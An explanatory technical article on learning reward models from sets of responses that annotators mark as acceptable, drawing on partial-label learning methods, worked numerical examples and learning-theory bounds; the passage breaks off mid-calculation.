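# Learning reward models when annotators name several acceptable responses

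## What does an annotator tell us by naming several acceptable responses?

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt, with the score meant to reflect human approval. Developers of language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people's judgements replace a hand-written reward rule. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, lists other uses, including filtering training data and picking the best of several finished responses.

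Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and picks the better one. An annotator could instead look at several responses and mark every one they find acceptable. The marked responses then form a candidate set. Partial-label learning deals with roughly this kind of data. It trains a classifier on examples that each have a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. No published study seems to apply its standard methods to sets of language-model responses that people marked, so the evidence has to come from related work in classification, learning theory, preference optimisation, robot correction and the study of how people rate things.

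### Training on pairwise choices

The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links two hidden scores to the chance of a choice. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it the prevalent approach. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

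Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point has a 0.73 chance of winning, and one that leads by two points has a 0.88 chance.

Training works in the opposite direction, from recorded choices to scores. Developers collect pairs with a recorded winner and adjust the scoring function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss on one pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner, so the loss is 0.31 when that probability is 0.73 and 1.31 when it is 0.27. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

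The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. A comparison also never shows whether the winner was any good. Two answers to a medical question may both be dangerous, and one of them still wins. Calling a response "acceptable" does apply a standard, which is one thing an annotator can convey by marking a set but not by picking winners.

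The formula also relies on assumptions about people. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference in that number matters, and choices are independent across pairs and don't depend on who is choosing. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

### When neither response is better

Early work let people record that two responses were equally good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A rater could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers dropped the pairs that raters could not compare and recorded a tie as half a win for each clip. They remarked that ties still give the reward model significant information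 as long as they are not too common, but they were discussing a simulated rater that used the true game score.

The option then largely disappeared. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, point out that conventional preference datasets forbid ties and require a winner. They worked out what this does to the scores if a person with no preference simply flips a coin. Their starting point is an older extension of Bradley-Terry that gives ties a probability of their own:

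P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ · exp(r(B)))

The number θ is at least 1, and a larger θ means more ties. The probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of the two win probabilities. If A has a true lead of one point and θ = 2, A wins with probability 0.576, B wins with probability 0.155, and they tie with probability 0.269. If a coin flip decides each tie, A appears to win 71% of the time, and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives an estimated lead of 0.90. With θ = 5, more than half of the judgements are ties, and the estimated lead is 0.58.

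So the forced choice shrinks real differences, and the shrinkage grows with the share of ties. When two responses are exactly equal, it does not distort the average score gap, because the coin-flips balance out over many judgements. But with one judgement per pair, the reward model receives a confident label that is pure noise. Recording a tie as half a win for each response, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this randomness but not the shrinkage, because averaging the losses for the two possible labels gives the same expected loss as a fair coin-flip.

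The result depends on annotators breaking ties with a fair coin. If they favoured the longer response instead, the reward model would learn to score length, which is worse than added noise. There is also little human data to check any of this on. Liu and colleagues found too few preference datasets with human-labelled ties, so they used open-source language models to label ties in their experiments, which they name as their main limitation.

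Forcing annotators to pick one response also loses information that better arithmetic cannot recover. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how to check AI raters against human ones. It distinguishes forced choice, where the rater selects a single option, from response-set elicitation, where the rater selects every reasonable option. If everyone in one group finds both A and B reasonable and flips a coin when made to choose, while half of another group accept only A and half accept only B, forced choice gives an even split in both groups. No amount of forced-choice data would show whether the raters disagree or simply find both options acceptable. Response sets would show this, because each rater in the first group would select both options and each rater in the second would select only one.

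### The running example

We use one example from here on. A prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, and an annotator marks A and B as acceptable. A partly trained reward model scores the four responses 1.61, 0.69, 0.69 and 0, respectively.

To compare a set with these scores it helps to turn them into probabilities, and the softmax function does this. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

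p(A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D)))

The exponentials are 5, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With only two responses, the softmax reduces to Bradley-Terry, so between A and B alone, A wins with probability 5/7.

These numbers sum to 1. The 0.5 for A is the modelled probability that a person asked to pick one of the four responses would pick A. This differs from the probability that A is acceptable, since A and B could both have a probability of being acceptable close to 1. A softmax over the four responses cannot represent that, which matters later when we consider how to train a reward model on an accepted set.

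An annotator shown four responses can give four different answers if they must pick exactly one, and sixteen if they may mark any number, including none. How much of this added detail is useful depends on what a mark means.

### Three readings of the same mark

Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, point out that a written set can mean two things. An epistemic, or disjunctive, set describes incomplete knowledge. Somebody who knows only roughly when a president was born might give a range of dates, one of which is right, and the range will shrink as they learn more. An ontic, or conjunctive, set is itself the fact, and every member belongs in it, as with the set of languages a person speaks. Lecture slides by Dubois (2019), *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, illustrate both meanings with the same example. "English, French"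 may list the languages somebody speaks, or it may be a guess at their nationality at birth.

Under the epistemic view, the mark {A, B} means that one of the two responses is right and the annotator does not know which (the one-correct reading), while under the ontic view it means that both are right (the all-correct reading).

A third reading, some-correct, lies between these two: one or more members of the set are right, and others may be wrong. A wrong member is called a spurious candidate. *ProPML* (Struski, Pardyl and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of fruit that many experts label. Their pooled list has apple, banana, lemon, lime, orange, peach and pineapple. Four of these are in the picture, and experts listed the other three by mistake. Couso and Dubois also cover this case, which they call incomplete conjunctive information and represent as a set of alternative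 sets. In the running example, the truth would be {A}, {B} or {A, B}, and we cannot tell which from the annotator's mark.

The two readings give different counts. Suppose ten annotators see the four responses, and four mark {A}, four mark {A, B} and two mark {B}. On the all-correct reading, exactly eight of the ten accept A. On the one-correct reading, each annotator believes a single response is best but has only narrowed it down to the marked set. A is then the best response for at least four annotators and at most eight, and we can't narrow that range from the marks alone. Couso and Dubois show the same difference in general, deriving an exact probability for ontic sets (the all-correct reading) and lower and upper bounds for epistemic sets (the one-correct reading).

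Whether a longer list tells us more depends on what the annotator means by it. If the set is epistemic, meaning that one response is right and the annotator is unsure which, a smaller set is more informative, as Dubois notes, so an annotator who marks {A, B} has told us less than one who marks {A}. But if the annotator marks both responses because both are right, the second mark gives us an additional fact.

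In *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations*, Hüllermeier (2013) applied the distinction to machine learning and argued that the two views require different algorithms. With ontic data, the model should reproduce the observed sets. Epistemic data require disambiguation, which means working out during training which member of the set is correct. In the running example, the model already favours A over B by 0.5 to 0.2. On the one-correct reading, this is evidence that A is the correct response, and a learner may reasonably shift its weight towards A. On the all-correct reading, the same step discards B, a correct response, because the model happened to score it low.

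### Which reading does "acceptable" call for?

Partial-label learning assumes the one-correct reading. *Robust Partial-Label Learning by Leveraging Class Activation Values* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which there is a fixed list of at least three classes, and each training example has a non-empty candidate set and one true label that the learner never sees. Partial multi-label learning, a related field, assumes the some-correct reading and is the source of the fruit photograph example.

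An annotator who calls two responses acceptable normally means that both will do. Malik and colleagues apply the same standard in the Ties subset of their benchmark, which contains 102 of its 1,865 prompts. A typical Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and infinitely many wrong ones. A reward model scores well on it if every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. For example, it should score "red" and "green" above "brown", and closer to each other than to "brown". Among the top models in Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, scores on Ties ran from 67 to 91 out of 100, so some reward models that do well overall still score equally good answers differently. Such prompts fit badly into the usual single-winner format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of reward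 modelling that uses the benchmark, leaves out the Ties prompts because they do not suit its evaluation setting.

Annotators also make mistakes, which is the argument for the some-correct reading. A hurried annotator can miss a wrong date in a fluent response. Guerdan and colleagues account for such mistakes in their model of rating by distinguishing the options a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from the ones the rater actually marks. A rater may endorse an option they should not have, or miss one they should have endorsed.

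The one-correct reading does apply to some reward modelling data. If an annotator is given a mathematics problem with four different final answers, "A or B" probably means that one of them is right and the annotator could not finish the calculation. The interface and the recorded data would look the same if A and B were two good poems. The prompt and the instruction distinguish the two cases, so anyone who collects such sets has to decide in advance whether to ask "which of these might be correct?" or "which of these would you accept?", and record the wording.

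### The responses on the screen and the responses that exist

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels that includes the right one, but free text has no such list. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, a work of learning theory, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a theorem with many valid proofs, a specification that many programs meet and a chess position with several winning moves. They pair each input with the set of all its correct answers and count a prediction as right if it is in that set. They then distinguish a learner that sees the whole set from one that sees a demonstration, which is a single correct answer and doesn't show whether any other answer is correct.

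An annotator's marks give us more information than a demonstration, but far less than the whole set of correct responses. Even the rainbow question, with its seven colours, has too many correct responses for any annotator to list, because "Red.", "One is red" and "Red, for example" count separately. At best, the annotator can mark the correct responses among the four on the screen, which may certify two answers and perhaps rule out the other two.

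Unlike in classification, all the options may be wrong, because the four responses came from a language model. A careful annotator would then mark nothing, but partial-label learning requires a non-empty set. If the instructions require at least one mark, the set will contain no right answer even though the annotator made no error of judgement.

### The coverage assumption

Every method that learns from candidate sets needs some guarantee about the labels outside them. In partial-label learning, the coverage assumption guarantees that the set contains the correct label. *Rethinking Consistent Multi-Label Classification Under Inexact Supervision* (2025) states the version for partial multi-label learning, which is that the set contains all the correct labels. Every label outside the set is then known to be wrong, so the paper treats a candidate set and a list of ruled-out labels as two ways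 of writing the same data.

For free text, neither version can hold over all possible responses, so both have to refer only to the ones on the screen. Here is what the mark {A, B} then leaves open about which of the four are right.

| Reading | Coverage assumption | Possible sets of right responses | Possible sets without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-correct | The one right response is marked | {A} or {B} | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, or none of them |
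| All-correct | Every right response shown is marked | {A, B} | {A, B}, with or without C and D: four sets |
| Some-correct | Every right response shown is marked | {A}, {B} or {A, B} | Any set that contains A or B: twelve sets |

On the all-correct reading, A and B are right by definition, so coverage concerns only C and D. To assume coverage is to assume that the annotator read all four responses and held them to the same standard. That assumption fails if the annotator stops after finding two good responses, or treats "acceptable" as "among the best here". In this example, the model gives B and C the same 0.2. The mark on B is a reason to raise B, but the only reason to lower C is that the annotator left it blank, and a blank counts against C only if coverage holds.

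## How does a learner give less weight to the wrong members of a candidate set?

On the one-correct reading, only one of A and B is right. A learner can use only the candidate set and its own current probabilities, which are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. The methods below differ mainly in how much they rely on those probabilities to decide between A and B.

These methods all come from classification, mostly of images, where the same labels recur across thousands of examples. The running example treats the four responses as if they were four such labels.

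### Three losses for one set

When the right label is known, a classifier's usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to that label. The simplest extension to a set takes the mean over the members:

average loss = −(1/|S|) · Σ log p(j), summed over the members j of the set S

For {A, B} this average is (0.69 + 1.61)/2 = 1.15. The loss is lowest when A and B each have a probability of 0.5, so it penalises a learner for favouring either one. A model that gave A a probability of 0.98 and B 0.01 would have a loss of 2.31, twice the current loss, even if A were right. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning*, object that several wrong candidates can overwhelm the right one.

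The minimum loss goes to the other extreme and counts only the candidate that the model already finds most probable:

minimum loss = min over j in S of −log p(j)

Here that is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Hüllermeier argued for this loss with an example from regression. Suppose we know each measurement only as an interval and expect the points to lie on a straight line. Some choices of points within the intervals fit a line better than others, so the assumption of a line is evidence about where the points really were. The loss applies the same logic to labels by judging a model on the candidate that gives it the lowest loss. This is only as reliable as the model's assumptions, which Hüllermeier says his approach takes for granted. The literature also calls the loss the optimistic superset loss. Javanmardi, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Partially Labeled Data*, note that the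 infimum loss of Cabannes and colleagues (2020) is of the same type.

The set-level loss uses the total probability of the set:

set-level loss = −log Σ p(j), summed over the members j of S

This gives −log 0.7 = 0.36. The loss reaches zero once all the probability lies inside the set, however it is split among the members. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020) derives this loss, up to a constant, from the assumption that every set containing the right label, except the set of all labels, is equally likely.

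For all three losses, the derivative with respect to the score r(j) is p(j) − w(j), where w(j) is the target that the loss sets for label j. A gradient descent step of size 1 therefore changes the score by w(j) − p(j). The average loss sets equal targets for the members, the minimum loss sets a target of 1 for the most probable member, and the set-level loss sets targets in proportion to the model's probabilities, here 5/7 and 2/7.

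| Loss | Targets for A and B | First change in A's score | First change in B's score | Probabilities of A and B after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | 0.46, 0.46 |
| Set-level | 0.714, 0.286 | +0.214 | +0.086 | 0.79, 0.14 |
| Minimum | 1, 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.93, 0.03 |

These figures are calculated as if each score could change independently, but in a network the scores share parameters, so changing one affects the others. Under the set-level loss, B's score rises at every step, but its probability still falls from 0.2 to 0.14 because A's score rises faster.

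All three losses set a target of zero for anything outside the set, so C and D lose 0.2 and 0.1 in the first step under each of them. The losses therefore differ only in how they treat A and B, and they depend equally on the coverage assumption.

### PRODEN and the set-level loss

Lv and colleagues preferred the minimum loss in principle, because only one candidate is right. Their worry was practical. If training picks the wrong candidate at the start, it concentrates on that candidate until the end. Their method, PRODEN (short for "progressive identification"), replaces the hard choice with weights that change gradually:

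1. Give every member of the set the same weight, 1/|S|.
2. Train the model on a batch of examples with the loss −Σ w(j) log p(j).
3. Replace each weight with the model's probability for that candidate divided by the total for the set: w(j) = p(j) / Σ p(k), summed over the members k of S.
4. Repeat from step 2.

In the running example, the third step gives A a weight of 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and B a weight of 0.286. The set-level loss uses these same weights as targets, and the two methods have the same gradient.

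Since p(j) is the exponential of r(j) divided by the sum of all the exponentials, the set-level loss is

log Σ exp(r(k)) over all labels − log Σ exp(r(k)) over the set

The derivative of the first term with respect to r(j) is p(j). The derivative of the second sum is exp(r(j)) divided by the total for the set, which is w(j) for a member and zero for any other label. The difference is p(j) − w(j). PRODEN holds its weights fixed while it takes a step, and they sum to 1, so its loss is

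log Σ exp(r(k)) over all labels − Σ w(k) r(k) over the set

Its derivative is also p(j) − w(j). A network's parameters affect either loss only through the scores, so the gradients for the parameters are the same too. The losses have different values (0.95 for PRODEN and 0.36 here), but this doesn't affect training, which follows the gradient.

The two agree because both are forms of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case the right label. EM alternates between estimating how probable each candidate is, given the set and the current model, and refitting the model to those estimates. PRODEN's third step is the estimate, and its second step is a partial refit.

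*Imprecise Label Learning* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2023) derives the same weights from maximum likelihood, assuming that the set depends only on the right label. The weights also require a stronger assumption, that {A, B} is equally likely whether A or B is right. Suppose instead that annotators mark {A, B} in 40% of cases where A is right but only 10% where B is right, perhaps because B is a common misreading of A. The correct weights are then proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 and 0.2 × 0.1, so A's weight is 0.91 rather than 0.71.

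The idea goes back to Jin and Ghahramani (2002). As Lv and colleagues describe it, their method fits an unknown distribution over the candidates by minimising its Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions, from the model's probabilities. For any fixed model, the best-fitting distribution gives each candidate j the model's probability p(j) divided by the set's total, and the remaining mismatch is −log of that total. Minimising the 2002 objective over this distribution therefore gives the set-level loss. Earlier EM methods trained the model until it converged before revising the weights. PRODEN's main change is to revise them during training.

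### Why early leads grow

Under the set-level loss, a member's score rises by w(j) × (1 − p(S)), where p(S) is the set's total probability. A started with 2.5 times B's probability, so its score rises 2.5 times as fast, and the gap widens. The growth slows as p(S) approaches 1.

This example gives no evidence that A is right. If B is right, the same arithmetic moves the model further from B at every step, and only other examples can correct it.

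In one example, 100 nearly identical photographs all have the correct label A. Sixty have the candidate set {A, B} and forty have {A, C}. The model initially favors the wrong label, B, giving A a probability of 0.2, B 0.5, C 0.1 and D 0.2. In each round, the learner computes the label weights for every photograph, then sets the model's probabilities to the average of those weights.

With PRODEN's weights, A rises from 0.2 to 0.44 in the first round, just ahead of B at 0.43. It reaches 0.61 in the second round and 0.75 in the third, and continues towards 1. A moves ahead of B because the forty sets without B give A more weight, which makes A more probable in the other sixty as well.

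A model trained with the minimum loss never recovers. The loss selects B for the sixty photographs and A for the forty, so the model moves to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. Those probabilities lead to the same selections in the next round, and the model predicts B for all 100 photographs.

Equal weights do better than that. They give A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, so the model predicts the right label, although its probability for A never rises above 0.5. This is a good reason for PRODEN to start with equal weights, because its first pass would put A ahead and later passes would increase A's weight rather than that of a label that got ahead by chance.

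If B had appeared in all 100 sets, no weighting of this kind could have separated it from A, and the starting probabilities would have decided the outcome. The consistency proofs in the next section cover how often wrong labels may appear with the right one.

The photographs in this example are so alike that the model has to treat them the same way. A large neural network can instead fit each example separately, in which case the forty sets may not help it with the sixty. Lv and colleagues rely on the observation that networks tend to learn frequent patterns in the first few passes through the data and memorise the exceptions later. The right label recurs across similar inputs, so it should gain weight before the network starts to memorise.

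Their experiments fit this account. They took standard image collections and added each wrong label to an example's set with a fixed probability. At a probability of 0.1, PRODEN came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the right labels. Two variants did worse, one that kept the weights equal and one that gave all the weight to the label that currently scored highest. A third variant revised its weights only every 100 passes, as older EM methods would. It kept up with PRODEN when the model was linear but did much worse with complex networks, which fit the initial equal weights before the first revision. Slow revision could hurt linear models too. On the small Synthetic Control dataset, with a probability of 0.7, this variant reached 48% accuracy, while PRODEN reached 95%.

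Zou, Xie and Huang (2022), in *Meta Objective Guided Disambiguation for Partial Label Learning*, rely less on early predictions. They point out that a barely trained model is bad at identifying the correct candidate, so they add a very small set of examples with known labels. Their method takes a trial training step, measures how giving each candidate more weight would change the loss on the known examples, and then gives more weight to candidates that would lower it. The known labels provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's own predictions. These examples must be labelled carefully, but the paper reports that the results are not sensitive to how many there are.

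### The same gradient but different accuracy

PRODEN and the set-level loss perform differently with deep networks, although they should perform equally well if they have the same gradient. *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* compares the set-level loss with a method that was derived differently from PRODEN but has the same algorithm. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that method reached 77.9% accuracy and the set-level loss 75.8%. With a different network and candidate sets that matched the theory less well, the figures were 68.2% and 56.1%. With linear models, the two were about equal.

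The paper attributes the PRODEN-style method's advantage to a tighter bound on its error and a deep network's better confidence estimates. These can't fully explain the advantage, because the set-level loss uses the same confidence estimates in its gradient. The methods also differ in the order of their steps, which the paper does not stress. The PRODEN-style algorithm computes an example's weights after training on that example and uses them only in the next pass, so the weights are always one pass old, except in the first pass, when they are equal. This probably limits early leads, since a candidate that gains probability doesn't gain weight until the next pass. Recomputing the weights just before each step would test this explanation, and should eliminate the gap between the PRODEN-style method and the set-level loss if it is right.

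For a developer, the lesson is that an implementation detail can cost more accuracy than the choice between two respectable formulas.

### What later methods add

The leveraged weighted loss, which Wen and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes how the learner treats labels outside the set. It gives each label its own yes-or-no loss ψ and adds a factor β:

loss = Σ w(j) ψ(r(j)) over the set + β · Σ w(j) ψ(−r(j)) over the other labels

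The first sum rewards high scores for candidates, and the second rewards low scores for all other labels. With a softmax, raising the candidates' probabilities automatically lowers those of the other labels. Here the developer uses β to control how strongly the loss pushes down the other labels' scores, and a larger β makes the method more dependent on the coverage assumption.

PiCO, from 2022, weights candidates using the network's internal features, the lists of numbers with which it represents each image. For every class, it keeps a prototype, a running average of the features of images currently assigned to that class. When an image has the candidates "husky" and "malamute", PiCO moves weight towards the one whose prototype is closer to the image's features. PiCO also uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. If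 this works, images of the same class cluster together, and the prototypes become more reliable for choosing between candidates.

Chen and colleagues went back to EM. They compute PRODEN's weights on a lightly altered copy of an image and train the network to reproduce those weights on a heavily altered copy. They also add a term that keeps the sizes of the predicted classes balanced. Their 2023 comparison, now mainly of historical interest, covers all of these methods. The table below gives accuracies in per cent for the comparison's hardest settings. The column headings give the probability that each wrong label entered a set. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of photographs, and CUB-200 has 200 species of birds.

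| Method | CIFAR-10 (0.5) | CIFAR-100 (0.1) | CUB-200 (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-level loss | 74.1 | 35.7 | 55.6 |
| Leveraged weighted loss | 86.2 | 53.5 | 39.7 |
| PRODEN | 87.8 | 56.8 | 62.6 |
| PiCO | 93.6 | 69.9 | 72.2 |
| Imprecise label learning | 95.9 | 74.0 | 70.8 |
| Training on the right labels | 94.9 | 73.6 | not reported |

Imprecise label learning beats training on the right labels in two of the columns. This advantage must come from the altered copies and the balancing term, because a set that contains the right label gives a learner no more information than the right label alone. Chen and colleagues, however, read the result as a sign that their framework generalises better. Most of the method's lead over PRODEN must also come from the altered copies and the balancing term, because the two methods compute their weights with the same formula. Much of the progress between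 2020 and 2023 seems to have come from better features rather than a better rule for dividing weight within a set.

PRODEN and PiCO are still in use. *Investigating ECG Diagnosis with Ambiguous Labels using Partial Label Learning* (2025) includes both among the methods it examines for reading ECGs.

PRODEN favours the candidate that is most probable given the image. VIPLL, the method in *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (Fuchs and Klein, 2025), also uses how well each candidate would explain the image. One network takes the image and its candidate set and outputs a distribution over possible label weights. A second network reconstructs the image's features from weights drawn from that distribution. If "bird" is right, a network that has learned what birds look like should reconstruct the features better from "bird" than from "aeroplane". Training rewards good reconstruction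 and, through a term with the same form as the set-level loss, putting weight on labels inside the candidate set.

VIPLL also uses prior information about how common each class is. A class must be at least as frequent as the sets that contain only that class, and at most as frequent as all the sets that include it. The same limits gave "at least four and at most eight" for the ten annotators in the first section. VIPLL chooses the most even distribution within these limits.

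Fuchs and Klein compared VIPLL with nine other methods on ten datasets, five with naturally ambiguous labels and five with added wrong labels. VIPLL had the highest average accuracy on seven of the ten. Its clearest win on naturally ambiguous data was on Lost, where it reached 78.5%, against 74.2% for the next best method and 73.4% for PRODEN. PRODEN, published five years earlier, came first by a fraction of a point on mir-flickr, another naturally ambiguous dataset. When Fuchs and Klein removed VIPLL's reconstruction step, its accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 80.8% to 52.9%.

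Those MNIST figures are surprisingly low for an easy task. In the 2020 comparison, the PRODEN-style algorithm reached 98.0% on MNIST with sets that averaged about 5.5 of the ten digits. In Fuchs and Klein's tests, PRODEN reached only 71.1%, even though the sets averaged only four digits. The somewhat different networks used in the two studies are unlikely to explain the 27-point gap. The bigger difference is how the studies chose the wrong labels. The earlier study drew them at random, while Fuchs and Klein made a digit more likely to enter the set if a trained classifier confused it with the right one, and made some digits appear as wrong candidates far more often than others.

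An annotator's mistakes are more like the second kind. The responses people wrongly mark as acceptable are not random but fluent ones with an error they overlooked, and they may overlook the same type of error repeatedly. Accuracies on randomly added labels are therefore a poor guide to how these methods would do with human annotations, and are probably too high.

### Optimistic and pessimistic targets

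The minimum loss is optimistic because it treats the candidate with the smallest loss as correct. A learner could instead treat the candidate with the largest loss as correct and train on that. For {A, B} that is B, with a loss of 1.61. One step then raises B's score by 0.8 and lowers A's by 0.5. Later steps favour whichever candidate has the lower score, so the two scores end up close together. This keeps the learner from ruling out B, but it doesn't help to identify the right label.

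Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, train both kinds of learner together. They use credal sets, whose members are probability distributions over the labels rather than single labels. If seven out of ten people label a photograph as A, the method requires a probability of at least 0.7 for A and leaves the other 0.3 open. The network has two outputs, each with its own target. The target for the optimistic output adds the open 0.3 to that output's currently most probable label, and the target for the pessimistic output adds it to that output's currently least probable label. With the running example's probabilities, the targets would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3). The prediction is the average of the two outputs, and the distance between them measures how much the annotations left unsettled.

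They tested this on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. The model's accuracy was 87.0%, the same as for an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and it needed much less computation. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.9 percentage points, against 4.3 for the ensemble. The methods it was compared with were trained on the plain vote shares and also had different designs, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the candidate sets.

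Wang and Chau prove their guarantee under their own version of coverage, which requires the true probability of A to be at least 0.7. They acknowledge that this may not hold with a finite number of annotators or an imperfect teacher model.

Optimism causes a different problem when a developer has only candidate sets to check a finished model against. Javanmardi and colleagues studied this for conformal prediction, a procedure that outputs a set of labels and guarantees that it contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. The procedure measures the model's errors on held-out examples. If it scores each example by the candidate the model rates highest, the errors look smaller than they are and the guarantee no longer follows. Scoring by the lowest-rated candidate preserves the guarantee but usually makes the output sets larger than necessary. A developer who measures a reward model's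 accuracy against the most favourable member of each marked set would likewise underestimate its errors.

### When several candidates may be right

Everything so far divides one unit of weight among the members, so any weight that A gains, B loses. That is wrong if both may be right. Partial multi-label learning, which uses the some-correct reading, gives each label a separate confidence:

q(j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(j)))

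The running example's scores become 0.83 for A, 0.67 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.5 for D. They add up to 2.67 rather than 1 because each is the probability that its own response is acceptable. This requires the scores to have a meaningful zero, which can be set from marks but not from pairwise comparisons.

The usual loss treats every label as its own yes-or-no question:

loss = −Σ [w(j) log q(j) + (1 − w(j)) log(1 − q(j))], summed over all labels

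The weight w(j) is the learner's belief that label j is right, and a step of size 1 changes the score by w(j) − q(j). A learner that treats every mark and blank as correct sets w to 1 for the marked responses, A and B, and to 0 for the blanks, C and D. The scores of A, B, C and D then change by +0.17, +0.33, −0.67 and −0.5. B rises more than A because its q is lower. C's score falls by 0.67, compared with 0.2 under each of the three softmax losses, so a mistaken blank does more damage here.

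Treating every marked response as correct ignores the possibility that some are wrong. The learner can't fix this by using the model's own confidence q(j) as the weight w(j), because the difference between them is then zero and the scores of the marked responses don't change. PRODEN can use the model's confidence because it assumes that exactly one candidate is right, so it can rescale the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. When several candidates may be right, there is no such total to rescale to, and the learner needs some other information to set the weights.

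The some-correct reading does give the learner a little information, namely that at least one member is right. If the labels are independent, the model's probability that this holds for {A, B} is 1 − (0.17 × 0.33) = 0.94. Given that it holds, A is right with probability 0.83/0.94 = 0.88 and B with probability 0.67/0.94 = 0.71. The scores rise by 0.05 and 0.04. Neither score is lowered because the other response is right, but the learner gains very little, because it already gave a high probability to at least one of the two being right.

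It learns much more if it knows how reliable the marks are. Suppose annotators mark 90% of acceptable responses and 20% of unacceptable ones. By Bayes' rule, the mark on B raises the probability that B is acceptable from 0.67 to 0.90, since

0.67 × 0.9 / (0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.2) = 0.90

The mark on A raises its probability from 0.83 to 0.96. A's score rises by 0.12 and B's by 0.23, somewhat less than if the marks were taken at face value and several times more than if the learner knew only that one of them was right. Many partial multi-label methods use other information, such as which labels tend to occur together, or the assumption that similar inputs should have similar labels. These regularities are plausible for fruit in photographs. For free-text responses, error rates may be easier to get, because a developer can have a careful expert recheck a sample of the marks and count the mistakes.

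## When do candidate sets hold enough information to find the right label?

In the example of the 100 photographs, no weighting rule could have separated A from B if B had appeared in every set. Whether any rule can work depends on how wrong labels get into the sets, and learning theory has fairly exact results on this. These results assume coverage and the one-correct reading, so we assume both here. All the experiments are on classification.

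### The ambiguity degree

*Learning from Partial Labels* (Cour, Sapp and Taskar, 2011) describes a method for naming the faces in the television series *Lost*. A screenplay shows which characters are in a scene but not which face is whose, so each face's candidate set contains the names of all the characters in its scene. If two characters always appeared together, the candidate sets would not distinguish them. Most characters in *Lost* share scenes with a changing cast, and the method named faces with an error of 6% among eight characters and 13% among 32.

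Cour and colleagues measure the worst overlap with the ambiguity degree, written g here:

g = the highest value of P(z is in the set | input x, right label y), over all inputs x, right labels y and wrong labels z

At g = 0, every set contains only the right label. At g = 1, there is some input for which a particular wrong label always appears with the right one. If g is below 1, then for any input, each wrong label is sometimes left out. The value of g depends on how much the wrong labels vary as well as on the size of the sets. With four labels and one wrong label in each set, g is 1/3 if the wrong label is picked uniformly at random and 1 if it is always the same.

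A learner cannot observe its true error, but it can observe its set error, which is the share of examples where its answer lies outside the set. Under coverage, an answer outside the set is always wrong, so the set error is never larger than the true error. And a wrong answer falls outside the set with a probability of at least 1 − g. Together these give

set error ≤ true error ≤ set error / (1 − g)

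With a set error of 3%, the true error is at most 6% if g = 0.5 and at most 30% if g = 0.9. Cour and colleagues prove that neither limit can be tightened in general.

Because g describes the worst case, a few unusual inputs can raise it to 1. A second version of the bound excludes a fraction of the examples and adds that fraction to the upper limit. If g = 0.5 for all but 2% of examples, a set error of 3% means a true error of at most 8%. Another version bounds the error for each label separately, so the guarantee can still hold for other characters when two always appear together.

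### How many examples it takes

Suppose a learner chooses among N classifiers, one of which is always right, and discards any classifier that makes a set error. Take a classifier whose true error is at least e. On a random example it is wrong with probability at least e, and its wrong answer then lies outside the set with probability at least 1 − g. One example therefore rules it out with probability at least e(1 − g), and it survives n independent examples with probability at most

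(1 − e(1 − g))ⁿ ≤ exp(−n · e(1 − g))

There are at most N such classifiers, so the probability that any of them survives is at most N times this. If we want that to be no more than d, we need

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / (e(1 − g))

For N = 1,000 and e = d = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

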